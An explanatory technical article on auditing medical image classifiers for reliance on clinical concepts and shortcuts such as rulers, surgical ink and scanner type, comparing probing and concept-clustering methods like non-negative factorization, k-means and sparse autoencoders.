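# Verifying that a neural network does not rely on a given clinical concept

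## What it means for a classifier not to rely on a clinical concept

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns a score for each of several labels, such as "melanoma" and "benign mole". Medical versions read chest X-rays, brain scans and close-up photographs of skin, and some are sold as approved medical devices. Almost all of them are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until its scores fit a large set of labelled examples, without anyone specifying which image features it should use. Anything in those images that helps predict the label can therefore influence the score, even if it has no bearing on the disease.

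A hospital may therefore want to know that a classifier does not use some property, such as the patient's sex, the scanner model, or the ruler that a dermatologist laid beside a mole. One family of audits examines the inside of the network by grouping images, neurons and pixels into clusters, and an auditor interprets each cluster as a concept that the network has learned. "The model doesn't use rulers" can mean at least three different things, and whether it follows from finding no cluster that looks like a ruler depends on which meaning is intended.

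### Neurons, activations and concepts

A network computes its scores in successive layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and outputs a single number, called its activation for the input image. The first layer works on pixel values and the last produces the scores. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe the network as two parts, split at a chosen layer. If that layer has *m* neurons, then *f(x) = h(a(x))*, where *a(x)* is the list of *m* activations that image *x* produces there and *h* is the rest of the network. The scores depend on the image only through that list, so it is a natural place for an auditor to look.

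A clinical concept is a property of a patient, an image or an examination that a clinician can name, such as a blue-white veil on a mole, the patient's sex or a surgical skin marking. Some concepts, such as a band-aid, occupy a specific region of the image, while others, such as the slight difference in colour between images from two makes of scanner, have no location. Pahde and colleagues explain that a concept may correspond to a single neuron, but that several neurons can also carry the same concept, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. They add that a concept can lie in a weighted combination of many neurons, which researchers call a direction in the space of activations.

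### Shortcuts and legitimate evidence

A shortcut is a concept that predicts the label in the training data without being medical evidence for it. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the prediction becomes unreliable when the classifier is used on data from elsewhere. For example, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports that a melanoma classifier approved for the European market gave higher melanoma scores to moles with a violet surgical marking. The hospital can also be a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from another, and a network could recognise images from either of these two almost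 without error. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) found that a network trained to detect pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) did much better on patients who already had a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition.

A blue-white veil, a hazy bluish area over part of a mole, is a recognised sign of melanoma, and a dermatologist would worry about a classifier that ignored it. A ruler in the photo has no diagnostic meaning, but nothing in the network's weights marks this medical distinction. The tester therefore has to check for reliance on the veil and on the ruler in the same way, by testing whether the score changes when the feature is added or removed and the lesion is otherwise unchanged.

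A classifier can use some concepts both as legitimate medical evidence and as shortcuts. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) points out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a classifier may perform worse without information about sex or skin tone. The paper treats the influence of an attribute like age as the sum of a biological part and a shortcut part. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) deals with protected personal information rather than medicine. In its approach, an algorithm first finds where a program uses the information, and a person then judges whether that use is appropriate. Clinical audits can divide the work the same way, though an audit of activations can at most help with the first step.

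### Encoded, associated, used

"The classifier does not use rulers" might mean that rulers are not encoded, so nobody could tell from the activations whether a photograph contains one. It might mean that the prediction is not associated with rulers, so scores are about equally high for photographs with and without them. Or it might mean that the classifier does not rely on rulers, so adding one to a photograph while keeping everything else that matters fixed would not change the score. The hospital is asking about reliance, which is the hardest of the three to check.

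Encoding is the easiest to test, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from one layer's activations. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, a successful probe does not show that the network depends on the information. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained skin-cancer networks, inserting an artificial microscope artifact into 40% of the melanoma images for one network and into none of the images for another. When given images containing the artifact, both networks encoded it in their early layers because it was present in the pixels. In the last few layers, the network trained without the artifact had filtered it out, while in the other it still accounted for a large share of the variation in activations, right up to the score. Examining only an early layer would therefore have revealed little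 difference between the two networks.

In a less artificial case, Brown and colleagues could recover a patient's age from a skin-disease classifier with an average error of 9.58 years, compared with 13.29 for guessing and 7.32 for a network trained to predict age. Acne patients in the data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, so age could have helped the classifier detect acne. The team retrained the classifier many times, varying how strongly it encoded age, and tested whether the inequality in its acne detection across ages changed with it. They found no significant relationship (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). This does not prove that age had no effect on the scores, because the team measured fairness between age groups and a p-value of 0.07 does not rule out a small effect. It does show that strong encoding and a strong correlation in the data are not enough, even together,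 to establish a shortcut.

A network can also use information that a probe recovers only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined object-counting networks that keep separate activations for each image patch. In the middle layers, the activations for patches containing objects influenced the predicted count, although a probe could recover the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count accurately from the activations for those patches, but they no longer influenced the output.

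Absence of encoding would rule out reliance if it meant that changing the concept left every activation in some layer unchanged. The score could not change then either, because the later layers compute it from those activations alone. A failed probe, however, shows only that one simple kind of classifier, fitted to one set of images, could not recover the concept.

### Two small classifiers

To illustrate the differences, suppose a hospital takes chest X-rays of 200 patients, 100 with a portable machine at the bedside and 100 with a fixed machine, and the concept is the type of machine. The last layer before the score has three neurons. Neuron *e* responds to cloudy patches in the lungs, and its activation averages 3 on the portable images and 1 on the fixed ones because bedside patients are sicker. Neuron *g* responds to the grain of the image and outputs 1 on every portable image and 0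 on every fixed one. Neuron *t* outputs 1 if the image shows a metal tag and 0 if it doesn't. Technicians place the tag in 90 of the portable images and 10 of the fixed ones, and the difference is due to the machine.

Classifier A computes its pneumonia score as 2*e*, and classifier B computes it as 2*e* + *t*. Classifier C, a variant of B, computes 2*e* − 5*t*. The negative weight on *t* could arise if most tagged images in the training data came from patients who were recovering.

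| Classifier | Score | Average score, portable | Average score, fixed | Average change if the same lungs move from the fixed to the portable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2*e* | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2*e* + *t* | 6.9 | 2.1 | +0.8 |
| C | 2*e* − 5*t* | 1.5 | 1.5 | −4 |

All three classifiers encode the machine perfectly, since *g* alone identifies it. Classifier A encodes it but does not use it. Its scores are still strongly associated with the machine (6 against 2), but only because one group has sicker lungs. Classifier B also gives *g* a weight of zero, so an auditor who traced the grain neuron to the score would find no effect and might conclude that the classifier does not rely on the machine. But moving a patient to the portable machine raises the chance of a tag from 10% to 90%, which raises the score by 0.8 on average even though the lungs are the same. The tag is a proxy, meaning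 something correlated with the concept that stands in for it in the computation. In classifier C, the tag's effect happens to cancel the difference in sickness, so the two groups have exactly the same average score even though the machine matters more than it does in B.

Datta and colleagues' definition covers both B and C. A program makes proxy use of a piece of information when some intermediate computation is strongly associated with that information and also affects the output. Each condition has a numerical threshold. One of their examples has the same structure as C. A shop infers from purchases which customers are pregnant and sends them advertisements for baby products. To hide this, it also sends the advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at anything the shop sends. Receiving an advertisement is then uncorrelated with pregnancy, but the shop still uses the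 inference to decide who receives one.

Whether classifier B relies on the machine or only on the tag depends on what one holds fixed. If the tag counts as part of what changes with the machine, B relies on the machine. If a tester changes only the grain and leaves the tag alone, B's output stays the same. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) faced the same choice with a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but deliberately not body mass index. They divided the credit for each prediction among the features using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total among contributors. When the calculation broke the correlations between features, body mass index got no credit. When it kept them, body mass index got some, through the features it is correlated with. Chen and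 colleagues consider both answers legitimate, for different purposes, and recommend breaking the correlations when the aim is to explain the model itself.

Before it tests anything, a hospital has to choose what should stay fixed for each concept. This is easy for a ruler in a photo of a mole, because adding or removing the ruler doesn't change the mole. It is harder for sex, because body size and chest shape differ on average between men and women, and it is unclear which of these should stay fixed when an auditor asks what would happen if the patient's sex were different.

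### Which images, which weights, how large an effect

A claim of non-reliance also needs to specify a population of images. The +0.8 for classifier B holds for a hospital where technicians tag 90% of portable images and 10% of fixed ones. If they tagged every image, the machine would make no difference to B's score, even though B's weights would be the same. Measurements of activations can also shift with the images. Rane and colleagues used nine sets of images to audit the network that had never trained on the microscope artifact. Across the sets, the correlation between artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the network was the same each time, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artifact rose too, to as much as 12% of the total for all the concepts and diagnoses tested.

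The claim that a classifier does not rely on a clinical concept applies to one set of trained weights. Brown and colleagues compared chest X-ray networks that encoded age about equally well, with average errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average disparity in performance per decade of patient age was 1.6% for networks trained on data in which age and disease were unrelated, and 47% for networks trained on data in which the sick were about eleven years older than the healthy. For the purposes of an audit, a product retrained on new data is therefore a new classifier, even if its design and name stay the same.

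And some effect is almost always there, since nearly any change to the pixels moves the score a little. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure reliance as the score for the predicted class on the original image minus the score on a matched copy without the cue, and count only differences above a threshold. The predicted label need not flip. The auditor of a medical device needs a similar figure, a tolerance margin, which is the largest effect that he or she is willing to call no reliance. (There are statistical tests for showing that an effect lies inside such a margin.)

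Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) give an example of a bounded claim in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, a vendor's study of its own chest X-ray software. They set a margin of 0.05 in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. On 2,557 examinations, the software's AUC for detecting pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain was no more than 0.05 below its overall AUC. This is reassuring, but the test images came from the same population as the training images. The study also compared groups of patients rather than adding or removing a drain, so it could have missed a small effect of drains on individual scores.

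### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A classifier does not rely on a concept, within a margin *δ*, if its scores *S(x)* and *S(x′)* differ by at most *δ* for every image *x* in the relevant population, where *x′* is the same image with only the concept changed. A single image with a larger difference refutes the claim of non-reliance. In practice one wants more than one such image, to rule out a fluke, but a modest experiment can be enough to refute the claim.

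The surgical ink study shows that ink alone can change a classifier's output. Researchers photographed the same 130 moles with and without violet ink. Of the 107 benign moles, the classifier correctly labeled 90 as benign without ink and 49 with it. Cropping out the ink raised the number to 104. Since the moles were the same, differences between patients cannot explain the result. The chest drain evidence is less conclusive because it compares different patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. They acknowledge that the gap may be exaggerated because small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, even for radiologists.

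A test can miss a classifier's reliance on a concept if it tries only one version of that concept. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to photographs of 130 moles, one design at a time, and ran the images through a melanoma classifier already on the market. Without a scale bar, it correctly classified 87.9% of the benign moles. Four of the six designs cut that to between 0% and 43.9%, and the other two caused no significant drop. A tester who tried only one of those two would have missed how badly the classifier fails with the other four.

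The same problem occurs inside the network, where a concept can reach the score by more than one route. Wang and Lu gave classifiers ordinary photographs (birds against land or water, cars with telltale objects nearby) and matched copies with one visual cue removed. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free copy. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but little in later ones, because by then the cue's influence had spread to activations elsewhere. They have not tested medical images, but an audit can fail in the same way. An examiner who alters only the neurons that correspond to the ruler's location in the photograph can see no change in the score even though the ruler still affects it.

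## Clustering images, neurons and pixels together

An auditor who has no list of concepts to test can look for groups in the network's activations. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, group images, neurons and pixels in a single calculation. Their method needs only a trained network and a set of audit images, which the auditor runs through the network to examine it. It produces a list of factors, or clusters, that the auditor interprets as concepts.

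### From images to matrices

The auditor runs *N* images through the network and records each image's pixel values and the activations it produces. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), each with one brightness value per pixel. The matrix *Dᵢ* holds the pixel values for channel *i*, with a row for every pixel, and the matrix *Aⱼ* holds the activations for layer *j*, with a row for every neuron. Both have a column for every image. The auditor chooses which layers to include.

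The method approximates each of these matrices as a product of two smaller ones, *Dᵢ ≈ PᵢF* and *Aⱼ ≈ OⱼF*. The auditor also chooses the number of factors, *d*. The matrix *F* has *d* rows and *N* columns, and its entry in row *k* and column *n* is the amount of factor *k* in image *n*. Column *k* of *Pᵢ* is the pixel pattern of factor *k*, and column *k* of *Oⱼ* is its neuron pattern. An image's activations are roughly the sum of the *d* neuron patterns, each multiplied by the amount of that factor in the image, and its pixels are roughly the sum of the *d* pixel patterns multiplied by the same amounts. Because all the products share one *F*, a factor that is strong in photographs 12 and 30 has to account for both the neurons that fire on those photographs and the pixels that are bright in them.

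The computer looks for the patterns and amounts that minimise

*J* = Σᵢ ‖*Dᵢ* − *PᵢF*‖² + Σⱼ ‖*Aⱼ* − *OⱼF*‖² + penalties,

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix. The penalties discourage large entries in *P*, *O* and *F*. (In some experiments, Saini and Papalexakis instead fix the length of every pattern at 1.) Leaving the penalties aside, one could get the same answer by stacking all the *D* and *A* matrices into one tall table and factorizing that.

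No entry of *P*, *O* or *F* may be negative, which makes this a non-negative matrix factorization. If negative entries were allowed, one factor could subtract part of what another added, and no pattern would mean much by itself. The constraint makes each photograph a sum of parts, such as skin plus band-aid plus ruler. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give this as the reason non-negative factors tend to resemble parts of things.

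The objective contains no labels and no term for a factor's effect on the score. A factor therefore describes regularities in the pixels and activations, whether or not the classifier uses them. The objective also gives every squared error the same weight, so the larger matrix can dominate. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, while a late layer may have only 512 neurons. Unless the auditor rescales the matrices, the factors could mostly describe the photographs rather than the network.

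### A toy case

Suppose there are four photographs of moles, each with four pixels and one channel, and a layer with three neurons. A white ruler runs along the bottom of some photographs, and a pale band-aid covers the top left corner of others. The table gives the recorded numbers and two factors that reproduce them exactly.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Pattern of factor 1 | Pattern of factor 2 |
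|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top right pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left pixel | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right pixel | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Amount of factor 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Amount of factor 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | | |

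Photo 2 contains one unit of each factor, so the activation of neuron 3 is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. To interpret factor 1, the auditor first looks at the photographs with the largest amounts of it, photos 1 and 2, and sees a ruler in both. The pixel pattern is bright along the bottom edge, which is consistent with a ruler. The neuron pattern shows that neurons 1 and 3 respond to the ruler. Neuron 3 also responds to the band-aid, which the method allows because a neuron can belong to several factors.

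In practice the computer has to find the patterns and the amounts together. It starts from positive numbers and repeatedly rescales them. The rule for the amounts is

*F* ← *F* × (Σᵢ *Pᵢ*ᵀ*Dᵢ* + Σⱼ *Oⱼ*ᵀ*Aⱼ*) / (Σᵢ *Pᵢ*ᵀ*PᵢF* + Σⱼ *Oⱼ*ᵀ*OⱼF* + *λF*),

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and the outer multiplication and division work entry by entry. The top of the fraction measures how well a factor's pattern matches the recorded numbers, and the bottom measures how well it matches the current approximation. If the recorded numbers match better, the amount grows. Similar rules update *P* and *O* in turn.

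Suppose the patterns in the toy case are already correct, there is no penalty, and the current guess for photo 1 is one unit of each factor. The fraction is 8/6 for factor 1 and 4/8 for factor 2, so the amounts become 1.33 and 0.5. After two more rounds they are 1.81 and 0.26, approaching the correct values of 2 and 0.

Multiplying by non-negative numbers never makes an entry negative, and an entry that reaches exactly zero stays there. Lee and Seung proved in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that such updates never increase the error of an ordinary factorization. But Lin pointed out in *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that no one had shown that the updates end at a stationary point, which any best solution, even a local one, has to be. Different starting numbers can also lead to different factors.

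### The experiments on everyday photographs

Saini and Papalexakis applied the method to ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network. They had trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny colour photographs in 100 classes. The dataset's creators grouped these classes into 20 superclasses, such as "trees" and "flowers". The researchers analysed three layers and looked for 20 factors. To describe each factor, they added up its amounts over the images in each class and listed the classes with the highest totals. They didn't use the superclasses to train the network, only as informal names for the factors.

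Many of the factors are easy to recognise. One has tulips, roses and poppies as its top classes, and another has boys, women, girls and babies. But two factors both have willows, maples, pines and oaks at the top. A factor nicknamed "vehicles 1" mixes motorcycles and bicycles with tigers, and one nicknamed "reptiles" has caterpillars, skunks and worms as its top classes. Factors and concepts therefore don't match one to one, even on simple photographs with a well-known network. If the same happened in a medical audit, rulers might be split across two factors, or share one with something unrelated.

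The neuron patterns show which factors use the same neurons. For each layer, Saini and Papalexakis calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of patterns, which is 1 if two patterns have the same proportions and 0 if they have no neurons in common. They found that different factors overlapped less in the deeper layers, with a similar trend in VGG-11, an older 11-layer design.

The pixel patterns are harder to interpret. For a factor whose top classes are mountains, castles and bridges, the average pattern is blue at the top of the frame, green in the middle and red at the bottom. To turn a pattern into a mask, Saini and Papalexakis keep the pixels above its median value and lay the result over one of the factor's top images. This mask would cover about half the photograph even if the object were as small as a thin ruler.

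For one of the tree factors, the brighter half of the pattern is the right side of the frame. Saini and Papalexakis applied this mask to a picture of a willow and concluded that the right half was redundant, while the left half contained the basic shapes, contours and colours. Their calculation doesn't support that conclusion, because the pattern records where a factor's images tend to be bright. They did not test whether changing those pixels changes the network's prediction.

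They also examined single images by finding the 30 other images with the most similar amounts in *F*. The neighbours of one mountain photograph included images from both tree factors. An auditor could check an individual case this way, but similarity in *F* again gives no information about the score.

In a second version, Saini and Papalexakis dropped the pixel matrices and factorized only the activations. They added a group sparsity penalty, which pushes whole groups of entries in *F* to zero. This time they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and analysed it with images from CIFAR-100. They obtained one factor for trees, one for women, boys, girls and babies, and one for plates, bowls, cans and clocks. The network was not trained to recognize any of these, so a factor for rulers would not show that a classifier relies on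 rulers, just as a successful probe would not.

Saini and Papalexakis needed a separate test to connect the factors to predictions. They used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures the share of a class's images whose score for that class rises when their activations move in a concept's direction. They calculated it for each combination of factor and class.

Saini and Papalexakis cite medical diagnosis from X-rays and brain scans as a motivation, but they tested no medical images. They also report no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the second tree factor or the mixture of motorcycles and tigers would reappear from a different starting point.

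### Non-negative activations and fixed positions

The method requires activations of zero or above because a sum of non-negative patterns can't be negative. Networks that use ReLU, such as ResNet-18, meet this requirement because ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Many newer networks also produce negative activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) therefore used two relaxed versions of the factorization in *Archetypal SAE*, when they compared discovery methods on four large vision models. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the patterns but not in the amounts, and Convex-NMF builds each pattern as a weighted average of recorded activations. An auditor who instead set the negative activations to zero would lose any information they carried.

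Pixel values are never negative, but the rule causes a different problem there, because many of the objects that worry a dermatologist are dark. Violet ink and the black ticks on a ruler lower the brightness of the skin around a mole. Since patterns can only add brightness, no factor can represent ink as something laid over bright skin. It can appear only as a smaller amount of a skin pattern, or as a skin pattern with a gap in it. (The ruler in the toy case is white for this reason.)

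The pixel patterns also depend on position, because row 500 of *Dᵢ* is the same spot in the frame for every image. This may suit chest X-rays, where patients are in roughly the same pose and a metal tag often sits in the same corner. But a dermatologist can lay a ruler along any edge of a photograph, at any angle. The pixel pattern for rulers would then be blurred, or the rulers would split into several factors, one for each common position.

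The neuron matrices can have the same weakness. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters across the image and outputs a grid of activations for every filter. When the auditor writes these grids out as one long list, a filter's responses at the bottom left and top right end up in different rows. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, criticize an earlier factorization method for this, saying that it treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as two concepts.

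They solve this by averaging each filter's activations over the whole grid before factorizing, which removes the position. But averaging also dilutes small objects. If a ruler activates a filter in 2 of the 49 cells of a 7-by-7 grid, it contributes 2/49 of its activation in those cells to the average. CRAFT reduces this problem by using image crops, in which a small object fills more of the frame.

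### One formula for k-means, factorization and sparse autoencoders

Without its pixel matrices, the method of Saini and Papalexakis is a case of dictionary learning, which approximates activations as sums of a limited set of learned patterns. Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that several well-known methods for discovering concepts solve the same problem, which in the notation used here is to minimise ‖*A* − *OF*‖². Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) extend the list in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* and write that the methods "only differ in their constraints".

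| Technique | Rule for the amounts in *F* | Rule for the patterns in *O* |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, used in ACE | Each column has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | None |
| Principal component analysis | None | At right angles to one another |
| Non-negative factorization, used in CRAFT | Zero or above | Zero or above |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes them, and only a few per column are non-zero | None |

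The methods also differ in what a column of *A* stands for. It can be a whole image, a crop, or a segment that follows an object's outline.

Automated concept-based explanation (ACE) clusters image segments. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut each of about 50 images of one class three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures. They enlarge every segment to the network's input size and record its activations. The k-means algorithm then assigns each segment to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its segments and repeats. ACE then removes segments that fit their cluster poorly and gives each remaining cluster a TCAV score.

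In a network trained on everyday photographs, the most important concept for the class "basketball" turned out to be the players' jerseys. The ball mattered less. When Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training images, they found a jersey in 48 of them. This is good evidence that clustering can bring up a shortcut that nobody had thought to test. (Saini and Papalexakis list ACE as a method that needs supervision, but none of these steps requires anyone to label a concept.)

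K-means assigns each item to exactly one cluster. Applied to whole photographs, it would have to put photo 2 in the toy case, which contains both a ruler and a band-aid, in one cluster or the other. Cutting images into segments helps with such objects, but it can't isolate a difference in colour between two scanners, because the difference appears in every segment. Restricting each item to one cluster also makes the approximation worse. On the last layer of ResNet-50, Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.66 for k-means, 0.57 for non-negative factorization and 0.54 for principal component analysis.

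CRAFT allows a crop to contain several concepts. It uses the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because analyzing only correct predictions could miss biases. If a factor is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of it and factorizes them again, using activations from an earlier layer. It then estimates each factor's importance with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the score comes from varying that factor's amount. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced this mainly to two factors, one for dirt and one that resembled ski pants, which people often wear when shoveling snow.

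A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large set. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard version. ItLlm computes *h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*) from a list of activations *x*, then reconstructs the activations as *x̂* = *Vh*. Each column of *V* is one pattern, and *h* lists the amount of each pattern. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *V* to minimise ‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁. The last term, a constant times the sum of the amounts, pushes most of them to zero. Only *h* has to be non-negative, so the activations can have either sign.

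Sparse autoencoders also handle far more data, because they train in small batches. In *Archetypal SAE*, they rebuilt the activations of the four vision models more accurately than Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF did with the same number of active features, but their patterns varied more from run to run.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups neurons without using this formula. It starts at the output for one class and works backwards, keeping the neurons in each layer with the largest estimated influence on those already selected. It then groups neurons that respond most strongly to similar image patches. Each group therefore has an estimated link to the prediction, unlike the neuron patterns of Saini and Papalexakis. However, the method leaves out neurons with a small estimated influence, so a ruler group could be missing because its neurons' influence was underestimated.

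### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

Medical researchers have recently applied k-means, non-negative factorization and sparse autoencoders to activations, without pixel matrices. In *CLEAR-HPV*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that predicts from microscope slides whether a head or neck tumour is associated with the human papillomavirus. The classifier divides each slide into tiles. Qin and colleagues used k-means to sort the tiles' activations into ten clusters, then described each slide by the share of its tiles in each cluster. Some clusters matched tissue types that pathologists already connect with the virus.

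A simple rule based on those ten shares reached an AUC of 0.889, compared with 0.863 for the original classifier. Weighting the tiles by the classifier's attention gave an AUC of 0.843. These differences are small relative to the spread between test runs. The ten clusters evidently retain most of the information needed to predict the virus. But the classifier may use different information, since two methods can reach similar accuracy from different evidence.

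Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, ran CRAFT and two other factorization methods, ICE and FACE, on a network that recognises eye diseases in photographs of the retina. They measured how much the predictions deteriorated when they deleted each method's top concepts. FACE scored 0.863, CRAFT 0.850 and ICE 0.455 (higher is better), although all three preserved at least 99% of the network's predictions when they rebuilt its activations. So a method's accuracy in reproducing the predictions is a poor guide to whether its top concepts are the ones that matter.

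Their own method scored 0.954. It learns only the patterns and fixes the amounts in advance, using a separate model to measure how well each part of a photograph matches phrases such as "bright exudate flecks". A language model writes the phrases for each disease. This gives every factor a name, but a camera artifact missing from the phrases can't have its own factor.

Groups that study large general-purpose medical models have often used sparse autoencoders. *EXPOSE* (2026) applies them to pathology models, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies them to a model that processes both radiology images and text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) may be the largest of these studies, with 909,873 CT and MRI images.

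Using only ten features, the researchers identified anatomy with an AUC of about 0.80, compared with 0.907 for one model's full activations. That is 87.8% of the full AUC, but the percentage overstates the result because guessing gives 0.5. As a control, they also tested an untrained network with random weights. Some of their autoencoders rebuilt its activations about as accurately as those of the trained models, explaining up to 91.5% of the variation, but the resulting features identified anatomy poorly (AUC 0.61 to 0.65). A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the features mean anything. The images also showed only normal anatomy, so the study doesn't show how such features behave when disease is present.

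Sun and colleagues studied the problem most similar to the hospital's. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activations of a pathology model, and only 74 of the features were ever active across 7.7 million image patches. After inspecting the patches that activated each feature most, they linked five features to artifacts. They then trained a prostate cancer classifier on the features. Three of the ten features that contributed most to its predictions had no diagnostic content and corresponded to blurred areas and tissue edges. When the team set the unwanted features to zero and retrained the classifier, its accuracy stayed at 0.916 and its AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964.

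This worked partly because they built the classifier themselves and computed its score only from the listed features. A commercial classifier computes its score from the original activations, including any part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Inspecting 74 features is also manageable, but the largest dictionaries Wesp and colleagues trained had 8,192. Pahde and colleagues warn that even if an auditor inspects every pattern, none of them may represent the artifact.

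## How a concept can drive predictions without forming a cluster

Suppose an auditor factorizes the activations of a melanoma classifier, inspects every factor and finds none that looks like a ruler. Concluding that the classifier doesn't use rulers takes several further assumptions. Enough of the audit images must have contained rulers. The method must have had a factor to spare for them, and must not have scattered them over several. The auditor must have examined a layer where they show up. And whatever influences the score must also make up a noticeable part of the activations. Any of these can be false while rulers change diagnoses. (A ruler factor may also exist without anyone recognising it, or appear only in some runs of the method.)

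### Concepts missing from the audit images

If a concept occurs in 0.1% of patients and the auditor picks 1,000 patients at random, the chance that none of them has it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 patients. The expected number of patients with the concept in a sample of 1,000 is one, and a single image won't form a cluster. The chance of five or more is about 0.4%. Smaller audits can miss concepts that are more common than this. With about 50 images per class, as in ACE, a concept found in 2% of a class's images would be missing from 36% of audits.

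A concept that is rare in the audit images can be common elsewhere, so it may affect more than the one patient in a thousand that a hospital might be willing to overlook. For example, a scanner that produced 0.1% of a vendor's images may be the only one a particular hospital owns.

The choice of images matters even when there are many of them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). One of their methods, NetDissect, labels a neuron with the concept that best matches its strongest responses. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the collection. For example, it labelled neuron 239 "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For 32 concepts, they also calculated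 the direction in the activations that separates images with the concept from images without it. The directions identified their concepts fairly well (the mean AUC was above 0.85), but those from the two collections were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For instance, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. When the researchers summarised the network's "corn field" predictions as a weighted list of objects, dogs were near the top with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Such a list only records correlations, so it doesn't prove that the network uses dogs to recognise corn fields. These methods start from labelled concepts, whereas clustering has only the audit images to fit, so it should depend on those images at least as much.

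The paper recommends choosing images that resemble the training data. This is sensible for a hospital but insufficient, because a shortcut that was rare in training will also be rare in the audit. The hospital would need to add images that contain the concepts it is worried about.

### Too few factors, split concepts and unexamined layers

A method limited to 20 factors, the number that Saini and Papalexakis used, has to merge or drop patterns when the activations contain more than 20. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give an example of what can get lost. They trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report the value of one entry, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which is hard. The networks learned to do both perfectly on new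 lists. The researchers then reduced the last layer before the output to its two largest principal components. The networks still got the easy answer right every time, but their hard answers were no better than guessing until the researchers kept at least four components.

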